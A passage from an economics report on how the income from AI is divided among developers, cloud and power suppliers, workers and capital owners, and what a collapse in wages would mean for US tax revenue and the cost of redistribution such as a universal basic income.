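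Owners of ready-to-use data centres are collecting economic rent. Anthropic says in its filing that computing power under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable power under multi-year ones. If the premium were 50 percent, about $1.7 billion of the $5.0 billion that Anthropic paid in the third quarter would be a payment for scarcity, like the extra $60 per unit for a riverside site.

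Anthropic has signed long contracts to avoid paying such rents. Rijo puts its commitments at about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent, by value, of the $630 billion of contracts listed in the October filing. Under these contracts, Anthropic would lose if AI prices fell faster than use grew, because its revenue would drop while its payments to suppliers stayed the same.

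Cloud companies receive much of this money. About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and Anthropic has promised about $121 billion to Google's cloud business. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of about $46 billion in 2025 on sales of about $129 billion. Most of its customers were buying ordinary storage and computing, though, and the accounts do not list AI separately.

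Cloud companies' reported profits also depend on how long they assume their equipment will last. A company that buys $60 billion of chips and expects to use them for six years records a cost of $10 billion a year. If the chips are obsolete after three years, the true cost was $20 billion a year, and the company's reported profit was $10 billion a year too high. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own shares in the developers, so they gain if OpenAI and Anthropic become more valuable, even when selling cloud services to those developers earns little.

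The clearest gain from owning something scarce has gone to the owners of power stations. PJM, which runs the power grid in 13 eastern American states and Washington, DC, pays power stations to be available when demand is high. Its auctions set a price of $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year to May 2025, $269.92 for the following year and $329.17 for the year after that. A station offering 1,000 megawatts would have received about $11 million in the first year and $120 million in the third, without generating any more electricity.

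The closure of old power stations and changes to PJM's rules also contributed. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and planned data centres accounted for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the second year. Many of those data centres do work unrelated to AI. Other electricity customers pay a large part of the bill, so much of what power station owners gained came from households and businesses that may not use AI. Sellers of land near power lines have gained too, but their prices are known mostly from individual sales, which don't provide a national figure.

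### Firms that use AI and their staff

Workers could gain if employers shared the savings from AI with them. The best measurement comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbots to official pay records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers.

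Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay changed after ChatGPT appeared for people who used chatbots and people who didn't. Users may differ from non-users in other ways that affect pay, so they also compared workplaces where managers encouraged chatbot use with workplaces where managers didn't. Encouragement raised the share of workers using chatbots from 47 to 83 percent. They found no clear change in pay or hours in any occupation with either comparison, and the average effect was no more than about 1 percent in either direction.

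Users said that chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their working time. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3 to 7 percent of this gain reached workers as higher earnings. A person who earns $60,000 and becomes 3 percent more productive produces an extra $1,800 a year, and would receive between $54 and $126 of it. The pay records alone are less precise. If they rule out only changes in pay above 1 percent, workers could still have received up to a third of a 3 percent gain.

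The pass-through is much lower than the 30 cents in the dollar that American workers received from valuable patents. One likely reason is that a patent gives a firm excess profit to share, while any competitor can buy the same chatbot. Danish pay also often follows collective agreements that change only every few years. The surveys ended before AI agents could do hours of work unaided, so the time savings in 2026 may be much larger, though the share that reaches workers may not have grown.

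Experiments in customer support, software development, legal analysis and writing have found larger gains for particular tasks. Rinehart's *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026), testimony to the US Senate, lists these among the areas studied. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, and that the least experienced improved most. This measures the employer's gain in output, but not whether the staff earned more or whether the employer later needed fewer of them.

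Studies from 2026 suggest that the gains for whole firms were modest when the data were collected. In *Firm Data on AI*, Ivan Yotzov and coauthors surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Iñaki Aldasoro and coauthors used the spread of AI among similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt it. They estimated that adoption raised output per worker by 4 percent without reducing employment. The survey suggests that most employers had little gain to share. Adopters did gain if the European estimate is right, but it does not show how the gain was divided between customers, owners and staff.

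Young people looking for their first job may have lost more than existing workers have gained. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records up to mid-2025. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed workers of the same age in the same firms. Older workers in the exposed occupations kept their jobs, and pay hardly changed. Unusually heavy hiring by technology companies in 2021 and 2022 could explain part of the fall, although comparing workers within the same firm partly corrects for this. A study of average pay among employed people, such as the Danish one, would miss most of this loss.

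In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas wrote that revised American data showed signs that AI was raising productivity. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour grew about twice as fast as real hourly pay. If AI caused part of that growth, workers as a whole received less than a full share of it, but one year's figures aren't enough to separate the effect of AI from that of the business cycle.

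### What can be added up

Adding the users' $183 billion to the suppliers' profits would give a poor measure of each group's share. The $183 billion is what Americans say they would want for giving up generative AI, which they mostly get free, and nobody could spend or tax that amount. Nvidia's profit is money, but it comes from customers all over the world, not only Americans. Nearly half of the people in the survey use AI at work as well, so some of the value they report may also be counted in their employers' profits or their own pay.

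Adding a company's share value to its later profits would also count the same gains twice. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is today's value of the profits investors expect it to make. Its $895 billion of commitments are a cost to Anthropic and revenue to its suppliers, who must pay their own costs out of that revenue.

| Who | Amount | Date | What it measures | Can it be added to other rows? |
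|---|---|---|---|---|
| American users | $183bn a year | July 2026 | Stated value of access | No, it is not income |
| Anthropic | about $2.5bn | Q3 2026 | Adjusted operating profit | Roughly, to OpenAI's |
| OpenAI | −$10.9bn | Q3 2026 | Adjusted operating loss | Roughly, to Anthropic's |
| Anthropic's shareholders | about $1.5tn | November 2026 | Value of expected profits | No, it overlaps with future profits |
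| Anthropic's suppliers | $895.4bn over about 20 years | November 2026 | Promised payments | No, it is revenue before costs |
| Nvidia | $65.3bn | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Profit after tax | Not to profits before tax |
| Amazon's cloud division | about $46bn | 2025 | Operating profit | No, most of it is not from AI |
| PJM power stations | about $9.3bn | Year to May 2026 | Extra payments because of data centres | No, other customers paid much of it |
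| Danish chatbot users | 3 to 7% of the gain | 2023–24 | Pass-through to pay | No, it is a share and not an amount |

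## Who would earn the income if wages collapsed

In every case so far, production still needed people. Cheap yarn made work for weavers, cheap cars made work for mechanics, and companies that buy chatbots still employ staff to use them. Machine owners had to pay those people, so workers eventually received part of the gain. If wages collapsed, owners would no longer have to pay them, so history is a poor guide to who would receive the income. Economists have to use models instead, and their answers depend mostly on how completely they assume machines can replace people.

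In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel explain why it mattered that machines needed people. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As owners build more machines, each extra one earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this view, at least for the United States.

The history of growth also suggests that machines have not been able to replace people in general. If they had, factories could have multiplied without more workers, and each improvement in machines would have made the economy grow faster. Instead, the richest countries have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. But all of this evidence comes from machines that needed people, so it can't show what would happen if they no longer did.

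### The price of AI caps the wage

Suppose a country's call centres pay their staff $100 million a year, and the staff could earn $60 million in other jobs. An AI system then becomes able to do all the work for $10 million a year, which covers power, computers and the normal return on them.

No employer will pay people more than the AI costs for the same work. If developers compete and sell the AI at cost, call centre staff could keep their jobs only by accepting a tenth of their old pay, so they leave for the other jobs. The call centres spend $10 million on AI instead of $100 million on wages, and competition forces them to pass the $90 million saving on to their customers. The developers earn no excess profit, but part of the $10 million goes to the owners of the computers, the power stations and the land under them.

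If there are too few computers for all the work AI could do, employers bid for them until the AI costs just under $60 million, and the computers' owners collect about $50 million in rent. A single developer that restricts supply can charge the same price and keep the $50 million as excess profit.

The price can't go above $60 million in either case because the staff would rather answer calls for that much than leave. If AI spreads to the other jobs and pay there falls to $20 million, the staff would answer calls for $20 million, and nobody could charge more than that for the AI. A wage collapse would therefore shrink the profit on each task. A developer could still earn a great deal, but only by selling an enormous amount of work.

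### Whether capital would take nearly everything

Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can provide every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is plentiful. A shortage of workers then no longer limits what extra machines can produce, so owners can keep reinvesting without driving down their own returns, and capital's share of income approaches 100%. Some people might still have jobs, for example as athletes, because audiences may always prefer to watch humans. Such jobs would protect labour's share only if people kept spending a sizeable part of their growing incomes on the work these people do.

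Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, studied an economy that gets ever closer to full automation without reaching it. Every task is necessary, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. In their model

capital's share ÷ labour's share = (β ÷ (1 − β))^(1−ρ) × (K ÷ L)^ρ,

where β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. The harder it is to replace one task with another, the further ρ is below zero.

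When ρ = −1, the elasticity is one half. If machines do half of the tasks and there are two machines per worker, the ratio of capital income to labor income is one half, so capital receives a third of all income. If machines then take over 90 percent of tasks and their number rises to 162 per worker, the ratio is still one half. The machines' output has become so cheap that people spend two thirds of their money on the 10 percent of tasks that still need a human.

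In the extreme case, machines do 90 percent of tasks in unlimited quantities. Output is then 100 times what it would be without machines but cannot rise further, and the people who do the remaining 10 percent of tasks receive all of the income.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a more detailed model of this kind to American data. In the long run, labour's share of income falls to zero if machines eventually do everything, while capital's share falls to zero if a fixed set of tasks always needs people. If the human tasks keep dwindling but never disappear, capital's share settles at about a third. We can't tell from history which of these is right, because the answer depends on what happens to the last few tasks. The data on past automation are also rough. Jones and Tonetti measured which tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT's research tool,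 a step they call "heroic".

Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of these bottleneck tasks, so the largest gains would come late.

Even if some tasks always need people, capital can take nearly everything when automation outruns saving. Aghion, Jones and Jones mention this possibility in a footnote, and their equations show how fast automation would have to be. With ρ at −1, and automation as the only source of progress, the long-run result is

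capital's share = (growth rate + depreciation rate) ÷ investment rate,

and the economy grows at twice the rate at which human tasks disappear. Suppose a country invests 20 percent of its income and its machines lose 5 percent of their value each year. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, capital's share settles at 35 percent. At 5 percent a year it settles at 75 percent. At 7.5 percent or more it approaches 100 percent, because owners can't build machines fast enough for all the tasks that machines could do.

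The labour share could fall to near zero without wages collapsing, because total pay would still grow in most of these cases. By the same equations, total pay would start to fall only if machines took over more than about 15 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Wages would then drop towards the cost of a machine.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, quote Nordhaus's prediction that capital will eventually get "virtually all the cake", though the small amount of income left for labour will keep growing. They reply that this growth may not help workers much if the things capital produces remain expensive.

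### Software, computers and land

Capital's share of income could go to several groups of owners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates AI software from the physical capital it runs on, such as computers and robots. Developers can copy software instantly to any suitable machine, but somebody has to build the machine. Once AI can do all the thinking, physical capital becomes the bottleneck, and its owners collect most of the income.

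Suppose that in a simple version of their formula, physical capital and thinking each receive half of income, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half. If the amount of thinking grows tenfold while the stock of machines stays the same, physical capital's share rises from 50 to 91 percent. Software's share may rise sharply for a while before machines become scarce, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to fall towards zero eventually.

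That prediction holds only if software keeps improving faster than owners can add machines. Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case their formula would give software a steady share of income. They leave out monopoly, and a developer without close rivals could keep a larger share than its software would earn in a competitive market.

Land could become the next bottleneck. Korinek and Stiglitz expect landowners to collect all the rents eventually, but Trammell and Patel think this is a long way off. They estimate that natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income, not counting the value of city sites, and see little sign that this share is rising. The share would approach 100 percent only if solar panels and robot factories began to fill the planet.

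Many homeowners might gain nothing from a rise in land values. A modest house isn't used to make computers, robots or energy, and city land is valuable mainly because it is close to other people. Pasture in Montana could be worth more as a site for a robot factory, and the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of it.

Few people own much of the capital that would gain the most. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households hold 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent hold 39 percent, and the bottom half hold 1 percent. If all income went to shareholders in these proportions, the bottom half of households would receive 1 percent of it. Ownership of private companies, which include many young AI firms, is even more concentrated.

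### One seller of AI or many

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, by Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik, compares competitive and monopolised AI in the same model. One group of workers does tasks that AI can also do. A second group, the builders, can make AI or do other work that AI can't replace. In the main example, the groups are the same size, only builders can make AI, and each group initially earns half of all income.

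If total income before AI is 100 and many developers compete, the equations reduce to

replaceable workers' pay = 50 ÷ √A and builders' pay = 50 × √A,

where A is the productivity of AI compared with the point at which firms start to use it. When A reaches 4, replaceable workers' pay has halved and builders' pay has doubled. A monopolist makes less AI and charges more for it, which slows both changes.

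| AI productivity | Sellers of AI | Replaceable workers | Builders | AI profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | Many | 35 | 71 | 0 | 106 |
| 2 | One | 42 | 60 | 3 | 105 |
| 4 | Many | 25 | 100 | 0 | 125 |
| 4 | One | 35 | 72 | 12 | 119 |
| 9 | Many | 17 | 150 | 0 | 167 |
| 9 | One | 27 | 93 | 29 | 149 |

*Worked out from the paper's equations and the settings of its main monopoly example.*

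When only one firm sells AI and the AI's productivity is 2, replaceable workers have lost 8 and the monopolist earns only 3, so a tax on its entire profit could not make up their loss. The monopolist sells little AI then and earns a small margin on it, but even a slightly cheaper AI lowers the pay of every worker who competes with it. As AI improves, the monopolist sells much more. Jackson and Kanik find that its profit exceeds the workers' loss once productivity reaches about 5.9.

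This crossing point assumes that the government takes all of the profit. If it took half, the crossing would be at about 25 under the same equations. A tax on builders could pay the compensation much earlier. When many developers compete and productivity is 4, there is no profit, but builders have gained 50 and replaceable workers have lost 25. A 25 percent tax on builders' pay would cover the loss. Total income is also higher with competition in every pair of rows, so there is more to share.

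These results depend on several assumptions:

- People work the same hours whatever they earn, so taxes on pay do no harm.
- Displaced workers always find other work, though at lower pay.
- Each kind of input receives a fixed share of spending on final goods. Jackson and Kanik say that their main results also hold without this.
- The monopolist has no earlier research costs to recover. OpenAI, by contrast, still spends far more than it earns.
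- Labour alone makes AI.

The last assumption, that people build all of the AI, matters most here because it makes total pay rise in every row of the table. Some workers lose pay, but others gain more, so the model can't produce a wage collapse as this report defines it. Jackson and Kanik note that if AI also needs computers, energy, land or data, the owners of those things receive part of the income that goes to AI builders in the model. In a wage collapse, those owners would receive nearly all of it, and a government would have to tax capital income to raise revenue from the gains.

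### Countries that buy AI from abroad

If a foreign monopolist sells AI to the call centres for just under $60 million, the centres and their customers save $40 million, the staff lose $40 million, and the seller's $50 million profit goes abroad, so the country as a whole is no better off. If the seller were domestic, the government could tax the $50 million. If many foreign developers sold the AI at cost, customers would save $90 million and the country would gain $50 million overall, but there would be no excess profit to tax.

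Athey and Scott Morton show that a country can even end up worse off than it was without AI. In their main model, a foreign monopolist charges each firm an access fee plus a fee for every unit of AI it uses. Firms that adopt the AI no longer need any unskilled labour. The displaced workers all look for jobs in other services, which pushes down pay there. High access fees also mean that fewer firms can cover their costs, so buyers have less choice. The overall effect is

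living standards with AI ÷ without AI = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^a × (F ÷ (F + f))^(a ÷ (σ − 1)) × (new income ÷ old income),

where a is the share of spending that goes on products made with AI, F is a firm's other fixed cost, f is the access fee, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between firms. Suppose a is one half, σ is 5, AI cuts unit costs by 20 percent, the access fee adds 25 percent to fixed costs, and national income falls by 10 percent because the fees go abroad and wages drop. The three terms are about 1.12, 0.97 and 0.90, so people are about 2 percent worse off. If they had the same cost saving without the access fee or the loss of income, they would be about 12 percent better off.

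The monopolist usually charges the most that firms will pay before they go back to hiring people. If a government caps one of its two fees, the monopolist raises the other, so Athey and Scott Morton recommend regulating both. Each firm that adopts AI also pushes down wages, which makes hiring people cheaper for other firms. This limits what the monopolist can charge, as falling pay did in the call-centre example.

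The two models differ on whether expensive AI protects workers. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a higher price for AI keeps some replaceable workers in their old tasks and holds up their pay. Athey and Scott Morton assume that a firm switches to AI either completely or not at all, so a somewhat higher fee brings back no jobs but raises product prices. Displaced workers then face both lower pay and higher prices. The first model better fits firms that can mix people and AI within one job, while the second fits a call centre that has closed its offices.

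Athey and Scott Morton suggest that their model may also describe a country with its own AI firms if the profits reach few of its people. Such a country could tax those profits, whereas a country that imports AI would have to tax the sales or bargain with the seller's government. Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can make an importing country look more equal, because the richest owners live elsewhere.

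### What there would be to tax

The same automation can leave a government with very different things to tax.

| Who gains | When the gain is large | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | A few sellers restrict supply | Developers' profits, perhaps in another country |
| Owners of computers, robots, energy and land | Machines do nearly all tasks, or these inputs are scarce | Profits and rents across the whole economy |
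| Buyers | Developers compete and inputs are plentiful | Lower prices, which are nobody's income |

An economy could have very high capital income even if AI developers earned no excess profit. Suppose machines do almost all work, competition is strong, and capital receives 95 percent of national income as a normal return. A tax on AI developers' excess profit would then raise nothing, while a 30 percent tax on all capital income would raise 28.5 percent of national income if owners kept investing as before.

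A tax on capital could reduce investment and slow growth. In the fully automated version of the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, with no further progress in technology, growth equals the investment rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. If a unit of capital produces one unit of output a year and loses 5 percent of its value, investing 20 percent of income gives growth of 15 percent a year. If the government gave the tax money to people who spent all of it, and investment fell to 15 percent, growth would fall to 10 percent. Trammell and Patel expect the tax to slow growth more than it would today, but they accept this because they see almost no other way to stop inequality from growing. A tax on land rent would avoid slowing growth in this way, but it could raise no more than the rent itself.

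## Tax revenue against the cost of redistribution

The American government gets most of its money from taxes paid by people rather than companies. The table covers the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and uses data from the Treasury Department's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

| Source | Billions of dollars | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | 2,369 | 53% |
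| Payroll taxes for Social Security, Medicare and similar programmes | 1,523 | 34% |
| Corporate income tax | 293 | 7% |
| Customs duties | 154 | 3% |
| Excise, estate and other receipts | 147 | 3% |

The government spent $6,284 billion in those months, so it borrowed about 29 cents of every dollar it spent. *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (Lawder, 2026) puts the full-year deficit at nearly $2 trillion, or 6.2 percent of GDP. Any new payment to people who lose their wages would come on top of that.

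Corporate tax raises little revenue, although profits are a much larger share of national income than they were in 1980. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that corporate tax receipts in the first nine months were $86 billion, or 24 percent, lower than a year earlier.

### How much of it comes from work

RAND has published two figures for the share of federal revenue that comes from taxes on labour. Its August report says that individual and payroll taxes raised 84 percent of revenue in 2024, and describes both as taxes on labour income. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), a shorter brief on the same research, puts the share at about two-thirds.

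The first figure overstates taxes on work because it includes individual income tax on dividends, interest, business profits and gains from selling shares. Payroll taxes are 34 percent of receipts in the table. For labour taxes to make up two-thirds of receipts, income tax on pay must be another 33 percent, which is about 62 percent of the individual income tax. The remaining 20 percent of receipts is income tax on other kinds of income.

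Withholding gives a rough check, since employers deduct most taxes on pay before their staff receive it. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* puts withheld taxes at $2,228 billion between October and April, or 67 percent of all receipts. That total includes some tax on pensions, and the government later refunds part of it, but two-thirds is still the better figure.

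Most other rich countries depend less on taxing labour. According to the economics column *Free Exchange*, taxes on labour raise about half of tax revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and taxes on consumption raise another 30 percent. Britain charges value-added tax at a standard rate of 20 percent on most purchases, which raises about 15 percent of government revenue. Such a tax keeps raising money when income moves from workers to owners, as long as the owners spend it. The United States has no national value-added tax.

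### The tax on 1,000 units

In the example of the 1,000 units, a machine replaced $100,000 of wages and saved $60,000. Suppose the government took 25 percent of those wages in income and payroll taxes. If the workers find no other jobs, the government loses $25,000 a year.

If one firm owns the machine and earns $60,000 of excess profit, the 21 percent federal corporate tax raises $12,600, about half of what the government lost. If competitors can enter freely, there is no excess profit and the tax raises nothing. An innovator who keeps a fifth of the $60,000 saving would owe $2,520. The other $40,000, which the firm spends on the machine and its power, is income to the people who supply them. That income adds to tax revenue only if those people and materials would otherwise have been idle.

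If the displaced workers instead soon find jobs at the same pay, the government still collects its $25,000, plus any tax from the machine's owner.

| Change in yearly tax revenue | Workers find equally paid jobs | Workers find no jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One owner of the machine | +$12,600 | −$12,400 |
| Free entry | 0 | −$25,000 |

To replace the lost $25,000 by taxing only the monopolist, the government would need a profit tax of about 42 percent, double the present rate. That would leave nothing for the workers, who have lost $75,000 of take-home pay. Even the monopolist's entire $60,000 profit would not cover both losses.

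### RAND's four cases

RAND sorts the possibilities for the whole country by the same two questions: whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether a monopolist sets the price of AI or developers sell it at about the cost of running it. It applies these questions to an economy in which AI replaces all human labour and to a transition in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

Even when a monopolist's profit replaces most of the lost wages, the government loses revenue, because it taxes a dollar of profit less than a dollar of pay. RAND concludes that closing this gap would require roughly doubling corporate tax rates, which implies raising the present 21 percent rate to about 42 percent. The example needed the same rate, but mainly because the profit was $40,000 smaller than the wages it replaced. Its tax rates on labour and profit were only four percentage points apart.

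Selling AI at cost is worse for the government's budget than selling it at a profit. Firms that charge more than the AI would cost lose their customers, and some of those firms pay a good deal of corporate tax today. Tax receipts would also fall if prices dropped so widely that national income in dollars shrank, which RAND warns could happen even if the country produces as much as before.

New jobs help in both pricing cases, but RAND finds that even if displaced workers find jobs with similar pay, the budget would suffer a shock like that of a recession. The table for the 1,000 units shows a better outcome, but it leaves out the months people spend looking for work, when they pay little tax and spend less.

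Tax revenue also depends on whose jobs disappear. Wenger estimates that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. These workers pay much higher tax rates than average. If one of them loses a $200,000 job and four other people find jobs that pay $50,000 each, total pay is unchanged but income tax revenue falls.

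### A forecast in which debt goes down

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, worked out four scenarios for the next 30 years. In the most extreme, "capital wins", all the extra income from AI goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Even then, federal debt after 30 years is lower by 49 percent of GDP than it would have been without AI.

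The Congressional Budget Office expects debt to rise from 101 to 175 percent of GDP over the period, so a reduction of 49 points would still leave it above today's level, at about 126 percent.

In this scenario, productivity grows by 1 percentage point a year more than the Congressional Budget Office expects, which makes GDP 35 percent higher after three decades. Dynan and colleagues had to estimate how much tax the government would collect on the extra capital income. They did so in these steps:

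- On new investments that earn only a normal return, the effective tax rate is about 10 percent. It is about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings.
- On existing assets and excess profit, a company pays 21 percent and its shareholders pay about 9 percent of what is left. Together that is 1 − 0.79 × 0.91, or 28 percent.
- If half of the income is of each kind, the average is 19 percent.
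- They lower this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

For comparison, the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their total income in federal taxes. After 30 years, the extra income would be about 26 percent of GDP, so a 25.9 percent tax on it would raise about 6.7 percent of GDP a year, and a 15 percent tax about 3.9 percent. The difference of 2.8 percent of GDP builds up over the decades. Dynan and colleagues calculate that debt would have been lower by 94 percent of GDP, instead of 49, if the richest fifth had received the extra income as both pay and profit.

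Much of the improvement comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, where everyone's income grows by the same proportion, this accounts for 30 of the 39 points by which debt is lower, while higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, so they fall behind when wages and profits grow faster. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "partly illusory", because Congress has usually let most kinds of spending grow with the economy. A government also could not use the same money both to reduce debt and to support displaced workers.

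### Why the two forecasts differ

RAND starts by removing wages that people earn today, while Dynan and colleagues mostly leave those wages in place and add new capital income. Dynan and colleagues assume that 6 percent fewer people work, with the losses spread over three decades. In RAND's cases, AI displaces either 10 percent of the workforce or all of it.

To see how much this matters, suppose an economy has $100 of income, of which workers receive $60, and taxes it at the rates from Dynan and colleagues, 25.9 percent on pay and 15 percent on capital income.

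| What happens | Change in revenue |
|---|---|
| $6 of pay becomes profit | −$0.65 |
| $6 of pay goes into lower prices | −$1.55 |
| All $60 of pay becomes profit | −$6.54 |
| Pay stays the same and capital income grows by $35 | +$5.25 |

Dynan and colleagues leave out the revenue lost because income that moves from the missing 6 percent of workers to capital is taxed at a lower rate. Including this would reduce revenue by only about $0.39 in this calculation. But if all pay became profit, the economy would have to grow by about 44 percent to keep revenue the same. The 25.9 percent rate suits the highly paid workers whom Wenger expects AI to hit hardest, so the losses in the first three rows would be smaller for workers on ordinary pay.

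The two forecasts are therefore compatible. A country can get richer from AI and collect more tax while most people still work, then lose revenue if AI replaces workers faster than the economy grows. Neither forecast covers the whole transition between these two stages.

### How much extra revenue growth would bring

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale estimated how AI could change government revenue by 2030 under present tax law. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) gives their main results. If AI makes the economy grow rapidly, the government would collect up to $216 billion (3.3 percent) more in 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if workers kept their present share of income.

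Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) adds that GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year in that scenario, and that revenue hardly changes in a slower one. The extra $216 billion is about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the Congressional Budget Office expects for 2030. It comes to about $635 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

Other, longer-term estimates are larger. Reason (2026) puts the gain from one extra percentage point of productivity growth at $143 billion in 2028, rising later to $834 billion a year, or 1.8 percent of GDP. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, finds that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could reduce deficits by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, but that effects specific to AI could cancel more than half of this reduction. These effects include higher spending on pensions and health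 care as people live longer, support for displaced workers, and the shift of income to capital.

Countries that import AI have less to gain. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates an average OECD country over ten years in six scenarios. Total tax revenue was roughly flat in the best case and 15 percent lower in the worst. After subtracting the cost of modest support for displaced workers, the largest drop was 28 percent. Revenue falls partly because the profits go to foreign companies that the country can't tax, and partly because buyers receive the gain as lower prices or free services.

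### ITIF's objection

ITIF thinks these worries are exaggerated. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) estimates how far labour's share of income would have to fall before the government collected less than it does now. With a starting share of 57 percent and revenue of $4.7 trillion, the share would have to fall to about 52 percent in a single year. Because the economy keeps growing, it would have to keep falling to hold revenue below today's level, reaching about 21 percent by the tenth year. ITIF considers this close to impossible, since displaced workers have always moved into other jobs.

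In ITIF's figures, labour taxes take about 17 percent of pay and all federal taxes take about 17 percent of GDP. Because the two rates are nearly equal, the calculation reduces to roughly

break-even labour share = 57% − (1 − starting GDP ÷ later GDP).

When labour's share is steady, revenue in the model grows by about 4 percent in the first year, close to the past growth rate of American GDP before adjustment for inflation. Some of the growth that protects the tax base is therefore inflation, which also raises what the government has to spend. With real growth of 2 percent a year, GDP would be about 22 percent higher after ten years, and the break-even share would be about 39 percent instead of 21 percent.

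Another simplification has the opposite effect and can overstate the lost revenue. ITIF subtracts the tax on lost pay but doesn't add any tax on the profit that replaces it. If the government collects 17 cents from a dollar of ordinary pay and 15 cents from a dollar of capital income, it loses only 2 cents when the dollar moves from pay to profit. It loses the full 17 cents if the dollar goes into lower prices instead.

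ITIF's arithmetic therefore gives good reason to doubt that a modest fall in labour's share would wipe out tax revenue. It is less relevant to a wage collapse, because displaced workers might not find the new jobs that ITIF assumes.

### What workers would need to stay as well off

The amount of money needed to replace lost wages depends on total pay, not on labour's share of income alone. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario for 2030 in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, labour receives 45 percent of income instead of 60, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that GDP in this scenario is about a third higher than it would have been without AI. Workers as a group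 therefore receive almost exactly what they would have received anyway, because 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60.

Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) turns this into an estimate of the transfer that would keep workers' total income on its old path. Suppose that without AI, GDP per person grows by 2 percent a year and workers receive 60 percent of it. After ten years of growth at a rate g,

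transfer as a share of GDP = 60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + g))^10 − labour's share.

If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and labour's share drops to 22.9 percent, the transfer is 5.3 percent of GDP (28.2 − 22.9). Tabarrok calls this manageable and suggests paying part of it by cutting payroll taxes, which are worth about 6 percent of GDP.

The same formula gives much larger answers for a wage collapse.

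| Growth per year with AI | Labour's share 45% | Labour's share 23% | Labour's share 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 37% | 55% |
| 5% | 0 | 22% | 40% |
| 10% | 0 | 5% | 23% |

*Transfer needed after ten years, as a percentage of GDP.*

Even if the economy grew 10 percent a year, workers who receive 5 percent of GDP would need transfers worth another 23 percent of GDP, while federal receipts today are about 17 percent. Cutting payroll taxes would also do little for people who no longer earn wages. These figures are totals for all workers, so some could lose everything while others gained, as Marginal Revolution acknowledges.

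A government might guarantee everyone a minimum income rather than replace lost wages. People living on the minimum would usually be poorer than before, but the cost would not depend on how much they used to earn.

### Paying everyone $15,000

Dynan and colleagues consider a universal basic income that would pay every person $15,000 a year, whether or not they work. A single person with no other income would be just below the poverty line, and the average retiree gets more than one and a half times as much from Social Security. The payments would cost over $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

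The profit needed to pay for it is the cost divided by the tax rate:

$5 trillion ÷ 0.21 = about $24 trillion, and $5 trillion ÷ 0.50 = $10 trillion.

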